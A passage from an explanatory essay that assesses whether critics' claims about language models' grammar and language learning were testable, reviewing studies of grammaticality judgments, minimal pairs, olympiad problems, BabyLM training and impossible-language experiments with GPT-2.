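| "Cannot in principle" learn meaning (Bender and Koller) | In-principle | Systems trained only on text | None | A text-only system that connects words with the world, or a better theory of meaning |
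| Simple sums are beyond "any pure LM" (Bender and Koller, quoted by Guerzhoy) | Capability prediction | Systems trained only to predict text | None | Such a system doing sums it hasn't memorized |
| "Useless for linguistics" (Bolhuis and colleagues) | Explanatory | LLMs | None | A finding about human language that came from studying an LLM and held up in people |
| "Will always be superficial and dubious" (Chomsky and colleagues, on the predictions of machine learning) | Capability prediction, if "dubious" means often wrong | Machine learning systems | None ("always") | A low error rate on new questions |
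| "Deep learning is hitting a wall" (Marcus in Nautilus) | Capability prediction | Deep learning | None, but in the present tense | Fast progress on the problems that were supposed to be stuck |
| "Scaling wouldn't get us to AGI" (Marcus in Communications of the ACM) | In-principle, about an observable result | Models improved only by scaling | None | AGI from scaling alone |
| Human-like AI is "intrinsically computationally intractable" (van Rooij and colleagues) | In-principle, with a prediction attached | AI made by learning from human behaviour | "The next few decades or so", for the prediction | An error in the proof or its application; for the prediction, a system that matches people on thorough tests |

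Only the last claim comes with anything like a date, and only the claim about sums names a task that anyone could set.

Guerzhoy sorts such claims by the supposed obstacle. It might be that no computer could produce human-level language, or that none could do so in a reasonable time. It might be that a network couldn't represent the necessary mechanism, or couldn't learn it from a feasible amount of data. Or it might be that language isn't computation at all. He finds that a surprising number of the arguments depend on limits to learning, because a large enough network can in theory represent a very wide range of mechanisms. If he is right, many claims that contain the word "cannot" are closer to predictions than they sound, because they depend on what networks will learn through training.

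Explanatory claims can have clear tests too. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* argues that a model's success in learning some impossible languages is enough to show that it doesn't learn as people do, however fluent its English. Other explanatory claims are harder to test. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) quotes Skidelsky's complaint that the usual arguments turn the hypothesis of innate grammar into either "a feeble empirical claim" or a piece of armchair knowledge.

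### "Truly", "understand" and "reliably"

A critic can dismiss any result by saying that the model isn't "truly" intelligent. If a model explains why apples fall and a critic replies that this isn't true intelligence, the critic should name a test that the model fails. Chomsky and colleagues did offer a test, writing that true intelligence is "demonstrated in the ability to think and express improbable but insightful things". People can judge whether an idea is improbable and insightful, so a model could meet at least the "express" half of this condition. Chomsky and colleagues would then have to argue that the model had expressed the idea without thinking it.

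Claims that models don't understand language are harder to classify. Bender and Koller expected a lack of understanding to show up in behaviour, but many arguments against machine understanding don't imply that it will. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) distinguishes two of them. According to the first, training to predict the next token fully explains what a model writes, so there is no need to suppose that the model has beliefs. According to the second, the way a model came by its words rules out understanding. Both are attempts to explain away fluent output, so neither implies that the output will be poor.

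A claim about what language models can do "reliably" must specify an error rate and a type of task, and whether it is true can depend on the model. A model receives "DEEPSEEK" as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes the letters hard to count. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 still counts letters reliably by working through them in writing, and describes it as better at the task than DeepSeek-V3, which answers without writing out the steps.

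At the other extreme, "reliable" could mean never wrong. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) contains a proof that no LLM can meet this standard. Put all the models in a list, $h_1, h_2, \ldots$, give each one its own question $s_i$, and define the right answers $f$ so that

$$f(s_i) \neq h_i(s_i) \quad \text{for every } i$$

Every model now gets at least one question wrong, and a more elaborate version of the proof makes each of them wrong infinitely often. But the proof gets this result by defining the correct answers to differ from the models' answers. The same method works against any list of computer programs, even programs that only add numbers, and always add them correctly, so the result isn't specific to LLMs. A model can also make infinitely many errors and still make them very rarely, just as there are infinitely many powers of ten but only one among the 900 million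 nine-digit numbers.

### Were the critics forecasting?

Critics often say that readers have mistaken their criticisms for predictions. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, Marcus wrote that he would raise the same concerns again, because progress in some areas doesn't mean progress in all of them. He also complained in his newsletter that Sam Altman had ridiculed him for saying that scaling would not bring AGI. By his account, the wall he had described was between deep learning and AGI, so a better chatbot was no evidence against it.

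A reader of the newsletter took the title more literally and pointed out that GPT-4, released a year after the essay, was a significant advance over GPT-3. I think most people would read "is hitting a wall" the same way. GPT-4 is good evidence against that claim but not against the one about AGI, so the two should be scored separately.

Marcus's 2022 essay began with a forecast Geoffrey Hinton had made at a conference in 2016, that deep learning would obviously do better than radiologists within five years. Marcus could hold Hinton to this forecast because it named a task and a date. Most of the critics' own claims name neither, so they are harder to prove wrong.

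Opponents have a better argument than the wording of a title. The critics offered failures as evidence, so successes must count as well. Let $H$ be the claim that no system of a certain kind can do a task. Then

$$P(H) = P(H \mid \text{fail})\,P(\text{fail}) + P(H \mid \text{pass})\,P(\text{pass})$$

The probability of $H$ before the test is a weighted average of its probabilities after a failure and after a pass, so if a failure would raise it, a pass must lower it.

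The two effects can differ greatly in size. Suppose someone thinks $H$ is as likely as not. If $H$ is true, a current system will fail 95% of the time and pass otherwise by lucky guesses. If $H$ is false, it will still fail 80% of the time, because it may be too small. A failure then raises the probability of $H$ from 50% to only 54%, while a pass lowers it to 20%. Failures by early models were therefore rather weak evidence about what all later models could do. A pass should lower the probability by less if the answer was in the model's training data, which is a real risk once a critic has published an example.

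Critics can reply that an example was only an illustration, which is a fair defence of "John is too stubborn to talk to", since the Times essay claimed only that a program "may well" misread the sentence. But on that defence, a misreading would not have supported the essay, because a correct reading would not have counted against it.

The critics' opponents also change the claim under dispute. Some treat a language model's solution to a mathematics problem as a rebuttal of a claim about how children learn to talk, but the solution doesn't address that claim.

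### Which system takes the test

Bender and Koller defined a language model as "any system trained only on the task of string prediction". That definition covers the original GPT-3 but not ChatGPT. Marcus's claim about scaling is similarly narrow, and a model that reached AGI with new kinds of training and tools would not refute it.

Suppose, for example, that a critic says no neural network trained on text can multiply two 20-digit numbers, and a model then gets the product by writing a line of Python. The model chose the right calculation, but Python did the multiplying, so the result doesn't refute the critic's claim. It would refute a claim that no chatbot would ever give the right product.

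Later systems can still refute some claims that rest on a narrow definition. In slides for the 2020 paper, Bender and Koller called large language models useful but "not nearly-there solutions" to the problem of human-like language understanding. That claim is about how far the models were from a solution, so it would be wrong if some further training turned out to be enough.

### A proof that human-like AI is out of reach

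van Rooij and colleagues tried to put an in-principle claim beyond the reach of examples by proving it. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build an algorithm that behaves like a person. Dr. Ingenia can collect samples of situations paired with what people did in them. The samples contain no errors, any method of learning is allowed, and a suitable algorithm certainly exists. Given a limit $K$ on the length of the program, the task is to find an algorithm $A$ for which

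$$\Pr_{s \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[A(s) \in B_s\right] \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution the samples come from, $B_s$ is the set of things a person might do in situation $s$, $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, and $n$ is the length of the description of a situation. The fraction is the score that random guessing would get. The margin $\epsilon(n)$ may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than $1/n^d$ for some fixed $d$. For example, if there are two possible behaviours, only one of them is human and $\epsilon(n) = 1/n$, then an algorithm for situations described in 100 bits needs to be right just 51% of the time. Dr. Ingenia only has to succeed with a probability that isn't negligible.

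The theorem states that this task is intractable, which means that the resources it needs grow out of all proportion as $n$ increases. (Like most such results, it relies on the unproven but widely believed assumption that certain hard problems have no fast solution.)

The proof uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. A solver receives strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and is promised that either some short, fast program predicts every label or no program of that length does noticeably better than guessing. The solver has to determine which is true.

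Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method. One could feed it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", run it several times and test the resulting programs on new samples. If any of them beat guessing, a perfect program must exist, and if none did, there almost certainly isn't one. The method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so Dr. Ingenia can't have such a method.

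van Rooij and colleagues drew a strong conclusion. Any AI system built within the next few decades or so, they wrote, is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one coherent capacity of it, such as language or reasoning. They told anyone who finds a system very human-like that "you are not testing it critically enough". In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), van Rooij and Guest added that the sun will die out before machine learning produces AGI.

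In the main published reply, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Guerzhoy argues that $\mathcal{D}$ changes meaning, from the distribution of human behaviour in the story about Dr. Ingenia to any distribution that a fast program could sample from in the proof. The second meaning includes labels produced by a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can work backwards from the result. A method could learn very well from people and still be useless on scrambled data. The theorem therefore shows only that some easily computed functions can't be learned from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

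Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour in the argument with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the argument would also "prove" that no network can learn to classify those photographs, although one did in 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones. Networks can learn these tasks because the data have structure and some networks have built-in biases that suit it. Human behaviour has plenty of structure too. For instance, people's chess moves nearly always follow the rules.

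A defender could answer that people can carry out almost any algorithm with pen and paper, including encryption, so some human behaviour is unlearnable. Guerzhoy replies that such behaviour may become much easier to learn if the data include the written working. If the data leave out a secret key, nobody could learn to predict the result, but this has little to do with human-like intelligence.

More general objections to arguments from complexity theory also apply. Gwern faults such arguments for ignoring constant factors and extra resources, and the forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* notes that the theory mostly describes how fully general solutions behave in the limit. The post's objection that the theory mostly concerns deterministic solutions is wrong about this theorem, which allows for chance and requires very little accuracy. But the point about limits is sound, because a proof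 about growth as $n$ increases doesn't establish how large $n$ must be before the task becomes impractical. "The next few decades" would therefore not follow even if the theorem did apply to human behaviour.

I think Guerzhoy's objection is decisive against the proof. He adds that he hasn't proved the opposite, so whether human behaviour can be learned efficiently remains open. Impressive performance wouldn't settle the question, because the theorem is about how closely an algorithm matches people. A system that proved theorems no person could prove, for example, would be very capable without behaving like a person.

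### A scoring rule

These conditions allow later evidence to count for or against a claim:

1. Score only what people can observe. If the claim is that models don't truly understand, use the test its author gave for understanding, and if there is none, leave the claim unscored.
2. Test a system that the claim covers. Count further training and tools only if the wording allows them.
3. Use new items as well as the critic's published example, and report how often the system succeeds, if possible beside the rate for people.
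4. Respect the tense. Judge a claim about current systems by the systems of its date. A single clear case can refute "never", whereas continued failure supports it only gradually.
5. If a failure was offered as evidence for a claim, count success on the same task against that claim, but not against other claims by the same author.

By these conditions, GPT-3's three-digit arithmetic counts against Bender and Koller's prediction about sums, and they were wrong about "any pure LM". The result would also refute their separate claim that such a system can't learn meaning, but only if adding numbers requires knowing what the numbers mean.

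## Whether models know the grammar of a language

Grammar is one of the easier abilities in this dispute to test, because linguists have long had a method for it. They show native speakers a sentence and ask whether it is well formed, which is called an acceptability judgment. Researchers have adapted this method to language models in two ways. Their choice between the two largely explains why one group reported in 2023 that models barely knew English grammar, while another reported a few months later that the same models knew it well.

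### Asking a model and comparing probabilities

The direct way is to ask the model whether a sentence is grammatical. The indirect way uses a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in a single grammatical feature:

(a) The label on the bottles is torn.

(b) The label on the bottles are torn.

A model passes if it gives (a) a higher probability than (b). The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. The first five words are the same in both sentences, so they cancel:

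$$\frac{P(a)}{P(b)} = \frac{P(\text{is} \mid \text{The label on the bottles})}{P(\text{are} \mid \text{The label on the bottles})} \times \frac{P(\text{torn} \mid \ldots \text{is})}{P(\text{torn} \mid \ldots \text{are})}$$

If the model gives "is" a probability of 0.20 and "are" 0.04, and "torn" is equally likely after either, then (a) is five times as probable as (b) and the model passes. A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun, "bottles", would fail. *Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Evaluation of Word Prediction Models* (2020) reports that researchers had by then used such pairs to test agreement, questions and several other constructions.

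### The 2023 test

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked models directly whether sentences were grammatical. Between November 2022 and February 2023 they tested ChatGPT and two versions of GPT-3, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. The sentences covered eight phenomena, including adjective order, agreement when a distracting plural is nearby, and clauses nested inside clauses. For each phenomenon they wrote or borrowed five grammatical and five ungrammatical sentences. They gave every sentence to each model ten times, for 2,400 judgments in all.

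| Model | Accuracy | "Yes" answers | Correct on grammatical sentences | Correct on ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 59.0% | 60.0% | 69% | 49% |
| text-davinci-003 | 55.6% | 89.1% | 95% | 17% |
| ChatGPT | 57.0% | 75.0% | 82% | 32% |

(The last two columns follow from the other figures, because half of the sentences were grammatical.)

The models did only slightly better than the 50% they would have scored by guessing. They mostly answered "yes", which gave them high scores on the grammatical sentences and low ones on the rest. Their answers also changed from one repetition of a sentence to the next about a fifth of the time. Eighty English speakers who judged the same sentences did not differ significantly from the models on the grammatical ones but were far more accurate on the ungrammatical ones. The speakers' answers also became more consistent with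 repetition.

Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned the relevant rules of grammar. To explain the failure, they cited Chomsky's 1957 point that "grammatical" does not mean "probable". They argued that language models are "unable to master the distinction" because they work with probabilities.

### The reanalysis and the rejoinder

Many people speak a language well but can't explain its grammar. Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, objected that the 2023 test ignored this difference, because a model could fail it merely by not knowing what "grammatically correct" means. They paired each sentence with one that differed only in the feature under test, and compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two. The models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability all or nearly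 all of the time on seven of the eight phenomena. The exception was nested clauses, where people had scored only 47.1%. An ungrammatical sentence of this type lacks a verb, as in "The key the guest the porter greeted was brass", and readers easily miss the omission.

The higher the probability a model gave a sentence relative to its partner, the more people had accepted it, with correlations of 0.74 for text-davinci-002 and 0.67 for text-davinci-003. People often disagreed with the official answers, too. For example, 43% accepted "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which Dentella and colleagues had marked as ungrammatical.

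Finally, Hu and colleagues repeated the direct test with a fairer prompt. In the original test, people had pressed one of two keys, while the models had answered freely. When the models got the same instructions as people, the two older ones still scored near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 were more accurate than people, even when scored with the 2023 answer key.

In *Reply to Hu et al* (Leivada, Günther and Dentella, 2024), the original team answered that the new test was easier than the one people had taken. More than half of its sentences were new, and it compared sentences in pairs, whereas people had judged them one at a time. The team argued that if probability reflects grammar, some cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best cut-off sorted only 58% to 60% of the sentences correctly, about as well as asking the models had done. They also objected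 to comparing people's judgments with models' probabilities, and to how Hu's team had marked the repeated direct test. The prompt had asked for "C" if a sentence was correct, and Hu's team had accepted "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as a "C" answer. That was a mistake, but one example doesn't show how much such mistakes affected the scores.

The argument about a cut-off is the most interesting of these. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, showed why it fails. A sentence's probability depends on its grammar but also on how likely anyone is to express its message. Suppose that speakers make an error in a fraction $\epsilon$ of their sentences, and that there are $K$ possible errors. For a message $m$, the correct sentence $s$ and a version $s'$ with one error have roughly these probabilities:

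$$P(s) \approx (1-\epsilon)\,P(m) \qquad\qquad P(s') \approx \frac{\epsilon(1-\epsilon)}{K}\,P(m)$$

Their ratio is $K/\epsilon$, which does not depend on the message. If one sentence in a hundred contains an error and ten errors are possible, $s$ is 1,000 times as probable as $s'$. But one message can be a million times as probable as another, so a single probability cut-off will misclassify many sentences. For example, GPT-2 gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons. Even a model that knew the grammar perfectly would give some ungrammatical sentences higher probabilities than some grammatical ones. Hu and colleagues predicted this overlap and found it in tests on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese.

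A minimal pair tests whether a model is sensitive to one grammatical contrast when the message stays almost the same, while a direct question tests whether it can give a verdict, which also requires understanding the question and not simply agreeing. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, warn against treating failures caused by such extra demands as a lack of competence. The early GPT-3 models seem to be an example, since they did very well on the pairs and badly on the questions.

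People can still judge whether a single sentence is grammatical, but a model's raw probabilities are a poor guide to that. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, looked for the missing information inside the networks. They took 50,000 ordinary English sentences, made corrupted copies by inserting, deleting or shuffling words, and trained a simple classifier to distinguish originals from copies using a model's internal activity. The classifier was better than the model's probabilities at identifying grammatical sentences in sets devised by linguists. It was worse than the probabilities at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, which suggests that it had learned something closer to grammar than to likelihood.

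The classifier also generally worked better than probabilities in six other languages, without further training. With Gemma-2-9B, it scored a randomly chosen acceptable Swedish sentence above an unacceptable one 83% of the time, compared with 66% for probabilities. For Chinese, the figures were 67% and 58%. This counts against Katzir's claim that the difference between grammatical and likely is "entirely foreign" to language models. But 67% is a weak result when guessing gives 50%, and the classifier may have missed information that the network uses.

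### Later models and other languages

Nobody appears to have systematically rerun the 2023 questions on the leading models of 2026. A rerun would be hard to interpret, because the sentences have been online since October 2023 and newer models may have been trained on them. *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025), the closest later test, had models rate sentences in English and Norwegian. GPT-4, by then an old model, scored 100% on two English constructions and 83% on a third, in which one question word belongs to two verbs ("What did Anna buy and Per sell?"). It scored 29% on the Norwegian version of the third construction. Futrell and Mahowald gave the newest ChatGPT and Claude a more fanciful prompt from another critical study, about an invented word, "glart", and judged the output "linguistically excellent". They tried only this one prompt, informally, and admitted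 to picking it because it suited their point.

Minimal pairs now cover many more languages. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025) contains more than 128,000 pairs on subject-verb agreement in 101 languages. *BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, October 2026) is a harder set of 12,866 pairs in 33 languages. It tests words such as "anymore", which usually need a negative. In standard English, "She does not drink milk anymore" is fine, but "She drinks milk anymore" is not. Children may not fully understand such words until after age 11 or 12.

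Güven and colleagues tested twelve multilingual models with downloadable weights and up to 70 billion parameters. All scored above 98% in English. They averaged 84% in Slovak, 83% in Nynorsk (one of the two written forms of Norwegian) and 78% in Icelandic, although the Icelandic test had only 47 pairs. The best model, Gemma-3-27B, reached 94% in Icelandic and averaged 98% across all the languages. The models that did best overall came from developers who deliberately included many languages in the training data. The low scores therefore seem to come mainly from a shortage of training text, since the same kind of network does well when it has more.

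To test whether the models merely prefer common strings of words, Güven and colleagues built a much simpler model that uses no more than five words at a time. It chose correctly in 63% of the pairs. Gemma-3-27B was right in 96% of the pairs that the simpler model got wrong, so familiar short strings can't explain most of its success. All the models made more errors when more words separated "anymore" or a similar word from its negative, but the effect was weaker in larger models.

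Some constructions are more acceptable than others without being clearly right or wrong. Most English speakers would accept "What did he go to the shop and buy?" more readily than "What did he wash the car and buy?" *Causal Drawbridges* (2026) compared people's ratings of sentences like these with models' preferences and found correlations between 0.54 and 0.80, depending on the model. The agreement is far from complete, but the models had evidently learned more than a simple ban on such questions.

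### Analysing language as linguists do

Most native speakers can use the grammar of their language but can't describe it. In *Large linguistic models*, Beguš, Dabkowski and Rhodes (2023) tested whether language models can describe grammar, and they later revised the paper to include an early version of the reasoning model o1. They wrote 90 new sentences and invented 30 small languages so that models couldn't repeat published analyses. Three graduate students in linguistics marked the answers and settled disagreements by majority.

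The first task was to draw tree diagrams for ambiguous sentences. "Eliza wanted her cast out" can mean that Eliza wanted a woman expelled or that she wanted her own plaster cast removed, and each meaning has its own tree. The second concerned recursion, in which a phrase sits inside another phrase of the same kind. In the third, the model had to mark where a moved word came from. For example, "when" in "When do you think she will arrive?" belongs with "arrive". In the last, the model had to work out the sound rule behind 40 invented words. In one invented language, consonants such as "f" and "z" doubled between vowels, as in "affo" and "pozzija".

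| Task | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees for ambiguous sentences | 33% or less | 33% or less | 33% or less | 63% |
| Trees for recursion | about 36% | about 36% | about 36% | 87% |
| Trees for movement | 20% | 20% | 27% | 93% |
| Where a sound rule applies | under 14% | under 14% | under 14% | 63% |

The older models often identified which sounds changed, but not where. They also did reasonably well when asked to extend a recursive sentence. o1 produced the most striking extension, turning "The worldview that the prose Nietzsche wrote expressed was unprecedented" into "The worldview that the prose that the philosopher Nietzsche admired wrote expressed was unprecedented". The result is almost unreadable but grammatical. Writers hardly ever produce such sentences, so o1 is unlikely to have copied the pattern from many examples.

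Beguš and colleagues suggest that o1 did better than the other models because of its written reasoning. Their results show that a model can apply linguists' methods to new material. But a linguist can analyse Finnish without speaking it, so the results don't show that o1 uses syntax trees when it writes English.

### The Linguistics Olympiad

At the International Linguistics Olympiad, secondary school students get a small amount of data from a language they have probably never seen and have to work out its rules. Earlier benchmarks for models mostly reused old problems. LingOly, for example, consists of 1,133 puzzles from the British olympiad, according to *LingBench++* (2025). Models had consistently done poorly on published problems, even though these may be in their training data.

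*The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) tested five systems on the five individual problems from the 2026 contest before they were published. The problems covered Central Alaskan Yup'ik, Yélî Dnye, Iquito, Sakurabiat and Komnzo, all languages with very little text online. Members of the official jury marked the systems by the same rules as the 255 human contestants, without knowing which system was which. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5 points, which would have placed it fourth and earned a gold medal, since the lowest gold-medal score was 70.0. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 60.5, which would have earned a silver medal.

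Weaker systems did badly. Sánchez and colleagues combined four mid-sized open models and chose the best of their answers to each task, but the jury gave those answers only 20.3 points. Two small systems that had to finish within 30 minutes on one modest chip got 5.9 and 2.5.

Prior knowledge of the languages probably doesn't explain Claude's score. When the researchers removed the languages' names and background from the problems, its score on automatic marking fell only from 60.1 to 57.2, well within the margin of error. Claude had read an enormous amount about other languages, though, and most of the students had presumably studied old olympiad problems.

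The jury found weaknesses even in the two best systems. Human contestants tended to build one compact account of all the data, while the models reasoned from one question to the next and sometimes contradicted themselves. The prompts encouraged this by asking for a separate explanation for each question. But the models also missed broad patterns. None of them identified the "-a-" that marks the more distant past in Komnzo verbs, for example, and some proposed complicated rules where a simple one would do.

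### Failed claims and remaining weaknesses

The Times essay's charge of "linguistic incompetence" was already wrong about English grammar when the essay appeared, since the GPT-3 models that did so well on minimal pairs were older. Dentella and colleagues were right that the models they tested judged sentences poorly when asked to. Their explanation has fared worse, because GPT-4 also works with probabilities and judged their sentences more accurately than people did.

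Models are still most clearly weak in languages with little training text. They also make more errors when related words are far apart, and their analyses of unfamiliar languages can be uneven. Most of the evidence for the first two weaknesses comes from fairly small open models, so the leading models may do better.

Generative linguists can accept all of these results, because their main objections concern how much text the models need and whether they could learn an impossible grammar just as well.

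## Whether models learn language as children do

Even if a language model spoke perfect English, generative linguists could still be right that children have an innate grammar. Their claim, nativism, concerns how little speech a child needs and which languages a child could not learn in the normal way. In Quanta Magazine's *Can AI Models Show Us How People Learn?* (2025), the linguist Tim Hunter explains that it makes little sense to call people hardwired to learn certain things without also calling them hardwired not to learn others. The relevant facts about a model are therefore how much text it needed and which other languages it could have learned just as easily.

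### How much language a learner needs

Kodner and colleagues objected that models need thousands of times as much language as a child hears. According to *Brains over Bots* (Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, 2025), a person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years.

Part of this difference probably has little to do with grammar, as Piantadosi suspected. Children also have more than words to learn from. Caroline Rowland of the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics notes that they explore objects with their hands and mouths and point at whatever interests them. The gap in data is good evidence that children have some advantage, but that advantage could be an innate grammar, a better general ability to learn, or a parent who names what the child points at.

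The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, makes the comparison fairer by limiting the training text. Entrants may use 100 million words, about as many as a child encounters in ten years, or only 10 million. The organizers reported that the winning design in the first round, when trained on 100 million words, scored higher on their combined tests of grammar, understanding and generalization than models trained on trillions of words. It did less well with 10 million. It learned by filling in blanked-out words using the text on both sides, instead of predicting the next word. Its success gives some support to Piantadosi's prediction about minor changes in design.

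Imitating how people teach children worked less well. Many entrants started training on short, simple sentences and moved on to harder text, but this didn't seem to help much, according to The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge*. Building in human-like biases hasn't closed the gap either. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* argues that when Tom McCoy and Tom Griffiths did this, their network became only slightly more efficient. Even so, *Bigger is not always better* (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that psycholinguists should work with models on this scale, since a model trained on the whole web is a poor stand-in for a child.

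High scores on these tests don't mean that a network can talk like a child. In August 2026 MIT Technology Review interviewed several researchers about how models compare with infants. *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes one of them, the Stanford cognitive scientist Michael Frank, who said that toddlers begin to produce sentences after hearing 10 to 30 million words, but if you train GPT-2 on 30 million, "you get a nonsense generator; you don't get a kid."

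Frank and the BabyLM organizers can both be right, because he was talking about sensible speech and many of their tests concern grammar. A network can apparently learn a good deal of English grammar from ten years' worth of words, but nobody has shown that it can learn to talk like a three-year-old from three years' worth.

### Sentences with a gap

Totals like these don't show whether the text contains enough evidence for any particular rule, so linguists have looked closely at sentences such as (a), in which "what" stands for the missing object of "repaired". They call "what" the filler and the empty place after the verb the gap.

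(a) I know what the mechanic repaired yesterday.

(b) I know that the mechanic repaired yesterday.

(c) I know that the mechanic repaired the van yesterday.

(d) I know what the mechanic repaired the van yesterday.

An English sentence must have both a filler and a gap or neither, so (b) and (d) are ungrammatical. A filler can be several clauses away from its gap, but a gap inside certain structures, called islands, can't be linked to a filler outside them. Relative clauses are islands, so "I know what the mechanic who repaired left early" is ungrammatical. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* describes island constraints as holding in virtually every known language. Parents rarely explain these constraints to their children, so nativists have long used them as an example of knowledge that children couldn't have picked up from speech.

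In 2023 Ethan Wilcox, Richard Futrell and Roger Levy tested whether networks learn the pattern from text. They used surprisal, the word-by-word training error measured in bits ($-\log_2 p$ instead of $-\ln p$). A word with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3 bits. If a network has learned the pattern, "yesterday" right after "repaired" should have a lower surprisal when the sentence began with "what" than when it began with "that", and "the van" should have a higher one. The networks' surprisal changed as predicted, even when the filler and gap were far apart, and the effect weakened inside islands. Wilcox and colleagues concluded that, for these sentences, the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument fails.

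Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir replied with harder cases. "Which letter did you burn without opening?" has two gaps, one after "burn" and one after "opening". The second is possible only because of the first, since "You burned the letter without opening" is ungrammatical. In "What did Anna buy and Per sell?", "what" is the object of both verbs. Networks trained on roughly as much text as a child hears did not master these patterns. One improved considerably after the researchers added examples of them to its training text. Lan and colleagues took this as tentative evidence that ordinary language contains too few examples, so children who master the patterns must rely on something beyond the language they hear.

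This is a clever use of the models, because it treats their failure as evidence about what the text contains. But it assumes that the networks learned everything a learner without innate grammar could have learned from that text. The BabyLM results show that some designs learn more than others from the same number of words, so a better one might need no extra examples. GPT-4's success with English sentences like the one about Anna and Per doesn't settle the matter, since it was trained on far more words than any child hears.

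### What people do with impossible rules

Impossible languages reverse the problem. Here a model counts as human-like if it has trouble learning.

The best-known evidence from people comes from a 2003 study by Mariacristina Musso, Andrea Moro and colleagues. They taught German speakers real rules of Italian and Japanese, along with invented rules that used the same vocabulary but depended on counting words. Activity in Broca's area increased as people got better at the real rules, but not with the invented ones. Bolhuis and colleagues cite this study together with one from 2002 that found a similar contrast using a made-up language.

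The brain scans differed much more than the learning did. Futrell and Mahowald point out that Musso's participants learned the impossible Italian about as well as the real Italian. They were also adults who already spoke a language, whereas nativism is mainly about children. Kallini and Potts note that it would be deeply unethical to raise children on an impossible language, and that people in laboratory experiments can't help drawing on the language they already know. Another famous study, by Neil Smith and Ianthi Tsimpli, was of a single man with an exceptional gift for languages. *Language Re-generation* (2026) concludes that the evidence is too limited to show where the boundary between possible and impossible languages lies.

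### Training GPT-2 on altered English

The Times essay claimed that models learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility" and linked to a single experiment on recurrent networks, published by Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers in 2020. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues tested the claim on transformers in *Mission* (2024). They made several versions of the BabyLM text, altering every sentence by a fixed procedure for each version. They then trained a small GPT-2 from scratch on each version five times, from different random starting points.

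The alterations below reorder "The cat sat on the red mat". (The real procedures moved tokens, which are sometimes parts of words.)

| Language | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | A new random order for every sentence | red the sat mat The on cat |
| Fixed shuffle | One arbitrary order for all sentences of the same length | on mat The red cat the sat |
| Local shuffle | The same reordering in each group of three, five or ten | sat The cat red on the mat |
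| Even-odd | Every second word first, then the rest | The sat the mat cat on red |
| Partial reversal | Reverse everything after a randomly placed marker, R | The cat R mat red the on sat |
| Full reversal | Reverse the whole sentence, including the marker | mat red the on sat R cat The |

The last group of languages used counting. Kallini and colleagues replaced the ending on present-tense verbs with a separate marker, S for singular or P for plural. In the control language, the marker came straight after the verb, as in "She paint S the old garden fence". In the impossible versions, it came four words or four tokens later, as in "She paint the old garden fence S".

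They measured learning by perplexity, which shows how uncertain a model is about each next word in text it hasn't seen. For a text of $N$ words,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(w_i \mid w_1,\ldots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in 20 has a perplexity of 20, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. A lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better.

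Ordinary English had lower perplexity than the shuffled languages throughout training. The random shuffle was hardest, followed by the fixed shuffles and then the local ones, which were easier when the shuffled groups were smaller. The reversed languages came much closer to their control in perplexity, and the counting languages differed only slightly from theirs.

Because that last difference was so small, Kallini and colleagues looked at how well GPT-2 predicted the markers themselves. It did best when the marker came next to the verb. It also learned to predict a marker placed four words later, but less well. A distance of four tokens was easier than four words, presumably because GPT-2 processes text as tokens.

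They then looked inside the networks by running each one on two sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, and copying internal activity from the plural sentence into the singular one. If the network then predicted a plural marker, the copied activity must have carried the information about number. In all three languages this information followed much the same path, from the position of the subject to the position just before the marker. The control network developed this path sooner, after about 1,500 training steps.

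Kallini and colleagues present this as a natural solution to an unnatural rule. But it counts against them when compared with the brain scans, because Musso's participants seemed to handle counting rules differently from real ones, whereas GPT-2 used one mechanism for both.

### Which difficulties count

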